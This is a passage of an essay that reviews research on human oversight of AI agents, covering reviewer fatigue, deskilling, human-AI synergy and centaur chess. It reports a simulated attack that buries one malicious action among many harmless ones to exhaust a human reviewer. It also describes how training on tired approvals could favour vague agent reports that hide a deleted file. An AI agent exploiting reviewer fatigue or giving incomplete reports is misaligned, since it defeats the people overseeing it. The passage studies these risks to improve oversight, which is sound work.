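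These were short exercises with planted defects, and the results depended heavily on the defect. Participants fixed 75 percent of the refund errors but only 8 percent of the errors in another task. The overall rate of 39 percent is therefore weak evidence of how many defects programmers miss in their own projects. Some participants also said they would have checked more if anything had been at stake.

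### How developers check agents at work

Laboratory studies can show what people miss, but not how much they would normally look at. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews held in July and August 2025 with 17 developers, most of whom used coding agents every day. It describes four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the work with it, watching while it runs, and reviewing the result.

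Most of the users never chose to read the agent's reasoning while it was working, and the few who looked at the log only glanced at it. They relied instead on rough signs of trouble, such as a task taking unusually long. One reason is that they had already divided the work into small pieces, which the agent finished quickly. Another is that interrupting the agent did not work very well. One developer found that once an agent had gone wrong, the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

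Developers put much more effort into planning, partly to save themselves work later. They argued with the agent about the design, asked it to justify its choices, and sometimes wrote the most important lines themselves. Reviewing was harder because they found it slow to read code they had not written, and they had to reread it after every correction in case the agent had changed something else.

To cope with this, many of them took shortcuts. Some treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had done good work. Others accepted code because it passed the tests, skimmed the agent's summaries for anything odd, or trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One developer, who had known the programming language Go for about a month, reviewed every line of a feature written in it, found that they "looked legit", and released it.

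Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can examine everything an agent does. That is fair, but relying on tests can fail: in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, every silent defect passed them. A plan can also mislead, because the agent may depart from it halfway through.

How closely developers checked the agent's work depended partly on the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code that had to work with other people's systems, while others let the agent do as it liked on prototypes they intended to throw away. This is sensible as long as the prototypes are actually thrown away.

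The 17 interviewees were experienced people at well-funded companies, and 12 of them worked for the researchers' employer. The interviewees gave their agents fairly small tasks. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight would have less chance of understanding its work and more reason to rely on shortcuts.

An AI agent can reach a correct result by a faulty method. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those figures across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent passed the test. The researchers discovered the error only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.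 On another set of flies, the same method might have given a badly wrong result.

This is a good argument for keeping traces, even though people often read them poorly. An accountant who sees only a correct total cannot know whether the method behind it will work next month. But the laboratory researchers evaluated agents for a living and had the time and knowledge to reconstruct what had happened.

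### Displays that help people find errors

The same laboratory also had a display that worked well. For a task about how flies walk, the lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs over two seconds. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If both lines rise together, something has gone wrong, and a biologist can see this at a glance without reading the agent's code.

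The plot lets people catch the error it was designed to show, but they can still miss errors that nobody anticipated. Some programming languages number the frames of a video from zero and others from one. If an agent confuses the two conventions, every label shifts by one frame, but the lines still alternate and the plot still looks right.

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest evidence that a better trace can improve understanding. Its tool, VibeTrace, draws a coding agent's recorded actions as a branching diagram and marks failed ones in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done, where it had gone wrong or why. They got 95 percent right with the diagram and 76 percent with an ordinary text log, and the diagram cut the time per question from 100 seconds to 44.

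The tasks differed, which may explain why this seems to contradict the Magentic-UI results. VibeTrace's users had a specific question to answer, so they knew what to look for. The participants who judged Magentic-UI's answers had to work out which of many steps might be wrong. A diagram with failures marked in red also helps most with errors that the computer has already detected. It would have shown no red marks for the agent that used one fly to represent a whole group.

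The displays that helped most let people compare the result with a definite expectation. The biologist knew that the legs should alternate, and a programmer who entered a charge and an equal refund knew that the balance should be zero. Users could likewise compare the specification display's list of assumptions with what they wanted. Lists of steps and process summaries gave users less to compare, and people tended to accept whatever sounded reasonable. A coding agent could apply this by pointing out which requirements its tests had not covered and, for one of them, asking the user what the result should be before showing what the code produces. None of these studies tested such a design.

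Showing an agent's work can divide people's attention, which offsets some of the benefits. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) looked at websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms or default settings that work against the user. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised an agent. But they had to keep switching between the agent's written plan and a live view of its actions beside it, and several said their focus had narrowed. Participants also wanted to make some decisions themselves, especially about payments, instead of checking the agent's choice.

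### When to ask, and what a rejected plan means

When an agent asks for confirmation matters as well as what it displays. MacLellan (2025) notes that an agent that asks only at the end may have to start again because of one early mistake, while an agent that asks at every step is tedious. The paper proposes estimating how long the user would need to confirm a step, diagnose and correct any error, and redo the work. The agent then interrupts when doing so would save time overall. This makes sense for mistakes that only waste time. For an action that nobody can undo, such as sending confidential data to a stranger, an agent should ask even if the interruption takes more time than it is expected to save.

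People can have more influence before the work begins. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people use four strategies to supervise agents on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's success at intervening to the same extent once a problematic action was visible. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they could tell, while the agent was working, that their judgement was needed.

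This fits what the developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues, that they planned carefully and seldom watched the agent work. It also suggests that planning helps mainly by preventing errors, not by making people much better at catching the ones that remain. Late review can still work. In an incident involving the UK AI Security Institute, a human reviewer stopped a change an agent was trying to make.

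Anthropic's figures may be further evidence in favor of plans. Users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of permission requests, so they are probably reading the plans more carefully. Plans are also easier to judge because they arrive less often, describe the work in ordinary language, and can be compared with what the user had in mind.

But users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, even if it contains no mistake. People often find out what they want by reading a plan. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study kept changing their goals, for instance by adding dishes to an order once they had seen the menu. Rejecting a plan also loses no work, whereas refusing a command may hold up a half-finished task. And there are probably far more plans that deserve some revision than commands that deserve to be blocked, so the rejection rates for plans and commands would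 differ even if users read both with equal care.

The 39 percent figure is therefore better evidence that people take part in planning than that they are good at finding faults in plans. Taking part is valuable in itself, because the one thing users know better than the agent is what they want. Anthropic's experiment did not test whether users would also notice a dangerous step. Someone could test this by planting a harmful step in an otherwise sensible plan and counting how many users object to that step.

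## Do attention and skill survive long supervision?

The experiments with coding and browser agents measured what people noticed over a few tasks. People who supervise agents for a living will do it for years and may gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge a plan or recognise a bad command. Engineers worried about this long before AI agents existed, because pilots and plant operators were already supervising machines.

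### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument that automation makes people worse at watching an automatic system and at taking over when it fails. These are usually the tasks that automation leaves to people. Designers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but they leave those operators whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate.

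Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting and correcting, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner again, and may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the process or from their own clumsy correction. They also take over only when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

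Knowledge fades in the same way, because people remember best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. People who control a plant by hand get this knowledge from their own recent predictions and decisions. Some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but nobody has that long in an emergency.

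Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator, since the operator has no good basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept.

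Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, later described the operator's running picture more precisely as situation awareness, which means perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment in which people did a navigation task with a computer adviser that then failed. Decisions after the failure were slower when situation awareness was lower. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness fell mainly because people had gone from actively working on a problem to passively receiving information about it. If so, a display may be less useful to someone who only watches it than to someone who uses it to act.

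Bainbridge's argument applies less strongly where people never need to take over. A programmer, for example, can often stop an agent and restore yesterday's code. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, but it is neither for an aircraft in flight.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest shortly after two o'clock, and the autopilot was flying the aircraft at 35,000 feet. Ice then blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, gives the following sequence.

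| Time | Instruments and aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. The speed on the left display falls from about 275 knots to 60. The stall warning sounds twice, briefly. | The copilot who is flying says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up. |
| 2:10:16 | The aircraft starts to climb. | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" and soon asks several times to descend. |
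| 2:10:36 | The left display is correct again, at 223 knots. | The flying copilot has lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft is still climbing. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. About 15 seconds in, all three speed displays agree, at 185 knots. | The flying copilot increases thrust and pulls the nose up again. |
| 2:11:42 | The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The displayed speeds soon become invalid and the warning stops. | The captain returns. |
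| 2:12:02 | The engines are at 55 percent. | The copilots say they have "no more displays" and "no valid indications". |
| About 2:12:17 | The speeds return, and so does the stall warning. | The flying copilot lowers the nose. |
| 2:14:28 | The recording ends with the nose 16 degrees up. | Both copilots have been moving their controls at once. |

According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the crew never recognised the stall. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The crew's recorded words suggest that they distrusted all their speed readings, although the left display had been wrong for only 29 seconds at first.

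The instruments made this harder. As Aviation Safety magazine explains, the stall warning did not work at measured speeds below 60 knots, so it stopped when the stall was at its worst. When the copilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed readings became valid and the warning came back. The crew may have thought that lowering the nose had caused the problem. The copilot may also have followed the flight director, a pair of bars that show pilots where to steer, when it showed that the nose should go higher, according to AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012).

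A better display might well have saved the aircraft. An instrument showing the angle between the wings and the oncoming air would have made the stall much easier to see, and a warning that kept sounding would not have made the right response seem wrong. But the crew failed to recover even during the 54 seconds when the warning worked, and all the speed displays agreed for part of that time. Both copilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months, but AVweb reports that they had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude under those conditions. They may never have had the skill they needed, which fits Bainbridge's worry about later generations better than the idea that experts forget.

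### Have experts lost skill by using AI?

The most discussed evidence comes from four Polish medical centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The tool marks possible polyps on a screen while a doctor examines the patient's bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

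Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without the tool, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients, a decline of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the tool, they found one in 25.3 percent of examinations, which was still below their earlier unaided rate.

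Something other than AI may have caused the decline. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may therefore have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this missing information important and suspects that the two groups of patients also differed in ways the statistical adjustments missed. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become much less skilled. In a reply to critics, Budzyń's team described the study as a source of hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions.

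A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who stopped using an AI tool for colonoscopy. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the tool, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before they had the tool and 27.2 percent after they gave it up. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but the increase disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last period.

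These results make a large, permanent loss of skill less likely. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Their decline could therefore be real but temporary. They may have looked less carefully because they were used to having help, and they might recover once they no longer expect it.

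In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may simply have shifted their effort to other parts of the examination. They regard this as harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

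Experiments can isolate the effect of AI better, but they cover much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave 11 fraction problems to people recruited online. About half had access to GPT-5, which already had the solutions. Everyone then tried three more problems without AI. Among the 585 people analyzed, the group that had had access to AI solved 71 percent of these three problems, and the other group solved 77 percent. People who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints, though participants chose how to use the AI.

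Fifteen minutes is too short to lose a long-held skill, so the people with AI had probably missed some practice or got used to not making an effort. Missed practice matters most to people who are still learning. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers, in which those with AI help had a weaker grasp of concepts and were worse at reading and debugging code. Engineers need these skills to review a coding agent's work. The effect of AI help also depends on its design. In a study of high-school mathematics summarised in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), unrestricted AI lowered pupils' later unaided scores, but a tutor that guided them through the work largely avoided this harm.

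The evidence that AI can keep beginners from learning a skill is therefore stronger than the evidence that it takes one away from experts. The damage could take a generation to become obvious, since today's experienced programmers learned to program without agents.

### Tired approvals as training data

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. It argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent wears down the attention and judgement that supervision needs. A user has to pursue their own goal, approve the agent's actions and foresee the consequences, while doing less and less of the underlying work. The evidence is stronger for fatigue than for lost expertise. Anthropic's testers, for example, blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, whereas the evidence for long-term loss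 of expertise depends heavily on disputed findings such as the Polish ones.

Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could make the agents harder to oversee. AI companies train and evaluate models partly on how users respond to them. A tired user may approve a plan because it reads fluently. If the company counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Users then have even less reason to look closely, and their careless approvals are used for further training.

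Suppose two versions of an agent tidy a folder and delete the same files. One reports, "All done, duplicates removed." The other reports that it deleted 31 files and was unsure about one of them, a draft of a contract. If users approve the first report more readily, training on their approvals will favour it without anyone at the company intending that, even though only the second report would have led users to rescue the contract.

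Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop and do not report a system that has gone through it. Its first step is plausible, given the evidence they cite that users prefer and trust models that agree with them. How strong the loop would be depends on how much weight a company gives to quick approvals. A company could weaken the loop by having rested experts review a sample of approved work and training on their verdicts instead.

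### Five remedies

Mitchell and colleagues propose some remedies that change the interface and others that change the job. The best-tested is to have users record their own answer before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tried this in a 2021 experiment with 199 people. The participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. One design made people decide before seeing the advice, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only if they asked. Overall, these "cognitive forcing" designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

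Companies that choose designs by asking users what they like may therefore well discard the ones that work. Choosing ingredients is also very different from supervising an agent that makes hundreds of decisions. Nobody would write down a view on each one, so the method probably suits a few important choices, such as which records an agent may delete.

In batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. The user is interrupted less often and can see whether related changes fit together. The argument is sensible but needs testing with agents. Reviewers of finished work can still miss a great deal, as the Magentic-UI participants did. Batch review also comes too late to prevent harm unless the agent works on a copy or its actions are easy to undo.

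Employers can also plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many a reviewer catches. Airport security services similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. Planted errors measure attention much better than approval rates do, because the employer knows which items the reviewer should have rejected. They may also help reviewers learn. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught more hidden defects after learning which of their solutions had failed, but a visible failure seemed to make them more careful only briefly.

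Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Reviewers have less reason to lose trust in the agent if they know that some errors are tests and find out afterwards which ones. They may still learn to spot only the kinds of error their employer plants. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees rather than to give them rest.

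Rotation moves people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. Regular work without AI is meant to preserve the skills reviewers need. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. Airlines already use simulators this way, and *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* notes that trainers routinely inject faults so that pilots practise diagnosing problems as well as flying.

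The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that alternating is enough. In the second period, the doctors did 648 of their 1,382 examinations, almost half, without AI, and those were the examinations in which they found fewer adenomas. If AI caused the decline, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of practice with AI switched off, but they also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. Separate measurement seems essential, because without it a hospital could not tell whether the practice was working.

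### When more review makes a system less safe

Rest and rotation matter because a reviewer can examine only so many cases well. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when an automatic check passes risky actions to a reviewer who gets tired. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *n* is the number of cases reviewed so far and *C* is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th case, half of them by the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

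Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, 10 of which are dangerous. The automatic check ranks them fairly accurately by risk and sends some to the reviewer. The agent carries out the rest without review. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the reviewer's queue, the formula gives these results.

| Actions sent for review | Dangerous actions among them | Average chance of catching each | Dangerous actions caught |
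|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 40 | 9 | 94% | 8.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 56% | 5.6 |

Reviewing all 100 actions instead of 40 adds only one dangerous action to the queue, but makes the reviewer much more likely to miss the other nine. Four reviewers with 25 actions each would catch all ten, so an employer could also solve the problem by hiring more reviewers.

Turan ran a simulation of this kind with 125 hand-labelled actions, most of them deliberately hard to classify. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64 percent of the actions to the reviewer and let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57 percent when every action was sent. Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones to exhaust the reviewer. When the check sent most routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one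 approved 40 percent of the time.

These results follow from the formula, and Turan says that the shape of the decline is assumed, not measured in people. The model also starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even when they were fresh. A company can't use the model to decide how many prompts to show. But the model shows that a company should not assume more prompts make an agent safer, and that it needs to measure how quickly its own reviewers tire, for example by planting errors for them to catch.

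### Will people adapt?

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that these problems will pass. On this view, people learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, so they may learn to supervise agents too, and it would be a mistake to design everything around beginners' habits.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for its user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan that the user has to keep in mind. They also argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt in time, and cite users' reports that their attention is failing and early measurements of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. Their distinction between judging a page and authorising an action is a good one. The brain measurements are weaker support, because lower activity during a task does not show that someone has lost the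 ability to do it.

People can probably adapt if they find out what they missed, but they seldom find out from experience alone. What they learn may also go out of date. A reviewer who has learned that an agent often gets its arithmetic wrong may keep checking the sums after a new model gets them right but makes a different mistake.

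## Does a person still improve the result once the machine is better?

Reviewers can make a machine's work worse as well as better, because they sometimes overrule it when it is right. As the machine improves, they have fewer mistakes to catch and more correct answers they could wrongly change.

### How often can a reviewer afford to be wrong?

Suppose a machine answers a question correctly with probability *a*, and a person then reviews the answer. If it is right, the person keeps it with probability *c*. If it is wrong, the person repairs it with probability *r*. The final answer is right with probability

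*ac* + (1 − *a*)*r*

The machine alone would be right with probability *a*, so the person helps only if

(1 − *a*)*r* > *a*(1 − *c*)

The left side is the share of all answers that the person repairs, and the right side is the share the person spoils. The table shows both for 1,000 answers if the person repairs 40 percent of the wrong ones.

| Machine's accuracy | Wrong answers | Answers the person repairs | Right answers the person can spoil before doing net harm |
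|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 40 of 900 (4.4%) |
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 20 of 950 (2.1%) |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | 4 of 990 (0.4%) |

At 99 percent accuracy, even a reviewer who never spoils a right answer adds only 0.4 percentage points.

The screen on which people review answers can change *c* and *r*, but not *a*, which depends on the machine and the information it had before it answered. A link to the evidence behind a claim might raise both *c* and *r*, by reassuring people about true claims and exposing false ones. But a display that just makes people more trusting raises *c* and lowers *r*. Someone who accepts everything has a *c* of 1 and an *r* of 0, and does not improve the result. To help, people have to be more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. This threshold is 4 when the machine is 80 percent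 accurate and 99 when it is 99 percent accurate.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists several ways people can fall short. They may reject a correct recommendation because they don't understand it, or interfere in a task the machine already does better. Both lower *c*. They may also trust a wrong answer because the system seems authoritative, or stop paying attention after a long run of right ones, which lowers *r*. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, for instance, the testers' *r* was about 5 percent for the dangerous commands that the automated check missed.

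The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is often wrong. If letting a bad action through does 100 times as much harm as blocking a good one, a reviewer with an *r* of 0.4 could block about 40 percent of a 99-percent-accurate agent's good actions and still prevent more harm than they cause. Permission prompts can be like this, since refusing a harmless command may waste a few minutes while approving a dangerous one may destroy a database. Medical diagnosis is usually different, because overruling a correct diagnosis can hurt the patient as much as accepting a wrong one.

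### What the experiments found

Researchers call it "human-AI synergy" when a person and a machine together do better than either does alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for this synergy in 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

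On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). A company that gives its staff an AI tool may therefore see their work improve without learning that the tool would have done better alone.

When the AI was better than people, adding people made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). The combination outperformed both people and the AI working alone when people were the better of the two (*g* = 0.46).

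In one set of experiments, people improved on the AI's results at one task and worsened them at another, although the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy of 73 percent were the same for both. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They classified pictures of birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI. These figures imply that people changed more than 5 percent of the AI's right answers on hotel reviews to wrong ones, and corrected at least about 63 percent of its mistakes on birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, a skilled person can improve the AI's results while a less skilled person using the same interface makes them worse.

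Neither explaining the AI's answers nor showing how confident it was made a significant difference to synergy. This is some evidence against the view that transparency alone makes people better reviewers, but the experiments used many kinds of explanation, so the effects of good and bad ones may have cancelled out.

The type of task mattered more. People and AI together lost accuracy when they chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27), but seemed to gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain could be due to chance, since only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. But it fits the earlier point that people can judge an illustration by whether they like it.

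In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the job in advance, which is too few to show whether that works better. Comparing the pair with the better of the person or the AI alone is also slightly unfair to the pair, because researchers can tell which was better only after testing both. Until a hospital has tested its software on its own patients, it may reasonably use doctors and software together.

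These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. But experiments with newer systems, which can write, discuss and revise, have so far still shown a loss. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

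Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so most research on working with generative AI cannot show whether people improved on what the AI did by itself. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work. They included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models were probably weaker than today's. If anything, this makes people look better in the results than they would alongside current models.

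*AutoAnalysis* found more synergy where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but there is good reason to expect it, because a machine that is better on average may still be worse on some cases. People can help if they review only those cases, as the raters did in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study. A designer should estimate *a* separately for each kind of case and send people the cases where it is low.

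### Can feedback make explanations useful?

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) think the 2024 results are too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. Participants typically answered about 30 questions in one session, without practice and without being told which answers were right. Without that feedback, they could not learn when the AI was reliable or whether a convincing explanation was a sign of a correct answer.

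Berger and colleagues went back to the 74 papers behind the analysis and found ten in which participants got such feedback. When people saw explanations without feedback, the person and machine together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31, 95 percent credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people got both, the pair tended to do better than either alone (*g* = 0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48).

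The positive result is weak evidence, since the interval includes zero and only four papers combined explanations with feedback. Their tasks included predicting whether offenders would reoffend, sorting beer reviews and identifying leaves. None of the ten compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback, so the tasks that included it may have suited people better. The gap of about 0.6 between explanations with and without feedback is more convincing, though its interval also reaches zero. These figures are a good reason to run a controlled experiment. Feedback also seemed to help in the study of hidden defects in code.

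People also learn less from feedback as machines improve. If an AI is right 80 percent of the time, 30 questions will include about six mistakes to learn from. If it is right 99 percent of the time, 30 questions have a 74 percent chance of including no mistakes, and a user would have to go through about 1,000 answers to see ten. An employer could speed up the learning by collecting the machine's past mistakes into a short training course, but somebody would have to know the right answers, and the course would need updating with every new model.

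### Chess with engines

Chess has a record of people working with machines from when the machines were about as good as the best players until they were far better. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov proposed "advanced chess", in which each player consults a chess program, or engine, and then decides on the move. The hope was that engines would supply the calculation and people the strategy. Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played the first match in León, Spain, in June 1998, and drew 3–3.

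From 2005 to 2008, online "freestyle" chess tournaments admitted any mixture of people and engines. Amateurs expert at using chess software won the first one, surprising those who had expected a grandmaster to win. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that teams of people and engines, known as centaurs, consistently won these tournaments even though engines could already beat any human player. People can therefore improve the results of a machine that is better than they are, at least for a while.

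Centaur chess, in which people play with the help of an engine, required a somewhat different skill from ordinary chess. Krakowski et al. (2023) followed 112 players who had taken part in ordinary, centaur and engine-only tournaments up to 2017. In engine-only games, people choose and adjust the engine beforehand but do not pick the moves. In ordinary games, a player rated about 180 points higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games, the player's own chess rating hardly mattered, but a typical difference in past centaur success changed the chance of winning by 7.6 percentage points. Draws rose from 39 percent of ordinary games to 54 percent of centaur games and 77 percent of engine-only games, so human skill of any kind had fewer chances to affect who won.

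By 2017 human help no longer seemed to improve the engines' play. An engine won a large freestyle tournament that spring, and the best centaur came third. In December, DeepMind's AlphaZero, trained through self-play, beat the strongest conventional engine. *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, then declared that the human "now adds absolutely nothing" to human-engine teams.

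That was slightly too early for correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use any engine. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes how people used to find what engines missed. In one game, the engines of the time recommended a move that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame. Edwards chose a move that led to a won endgame too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate. A game that began in 2020 shows how much harder this had become. Edwards found a long plan for forcing the opponent's pawns forward, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The rules allow a draw after 50, so Edwards tried something else and drew.

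The championship took more than two years, and The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counted one ordinary win in 120 games, leaving out a clerical error and the games of a player who seems to have forfeited. The next final had no ordinary wins. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins, all because one player had died. The player's ten opponents shared the title. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) says that about 98 percent of games in many tournaments are draws. Nickel helped organise a tournament to test a scoring system in which some draws earn more points than others.

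Because both sides had an engine and a person, these draws show that one person's contribution rarely beats another's. They are not direct evidence that people add nothing. Chess is also probably a draw when both sides play well, so even a brilliant adviser could not force a win against good play. People might remain useful for longer in a field without such a limit on results. Overall, the evidence suggests that human help often improved results until about 2008, was of doubtful value in fast games by 2017, and made almost no difference even in the slowest games by the early 2020s.

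People have no way to tell when an engine's move is wrong. A lack of transparency was probably not the main problem, because an engine shows its top-ranked move, the replies it predicts and a numerical score for the position, and a player can step through the moves on a board.

A simulation by Shoresh and Loewenstein supports this explanation. They paired Maia, a program trained to play like a strong human amateur, with Leela, which had learned only by playing itself. Whenever the two disagreed, a third program chose between their moves. When the two were of similar strength, Maia alone scored 40 percent of the available points and Leela alone scored 35. With a strong chess engine as the chooser, the pair scored 48 to 50 percent. With a program that had learned from results whose move to choose in which position, the pair scored 54. With an almost ideal chooser, which could simulate the rest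 of the game and the opponent's replies, the pair scored 80.

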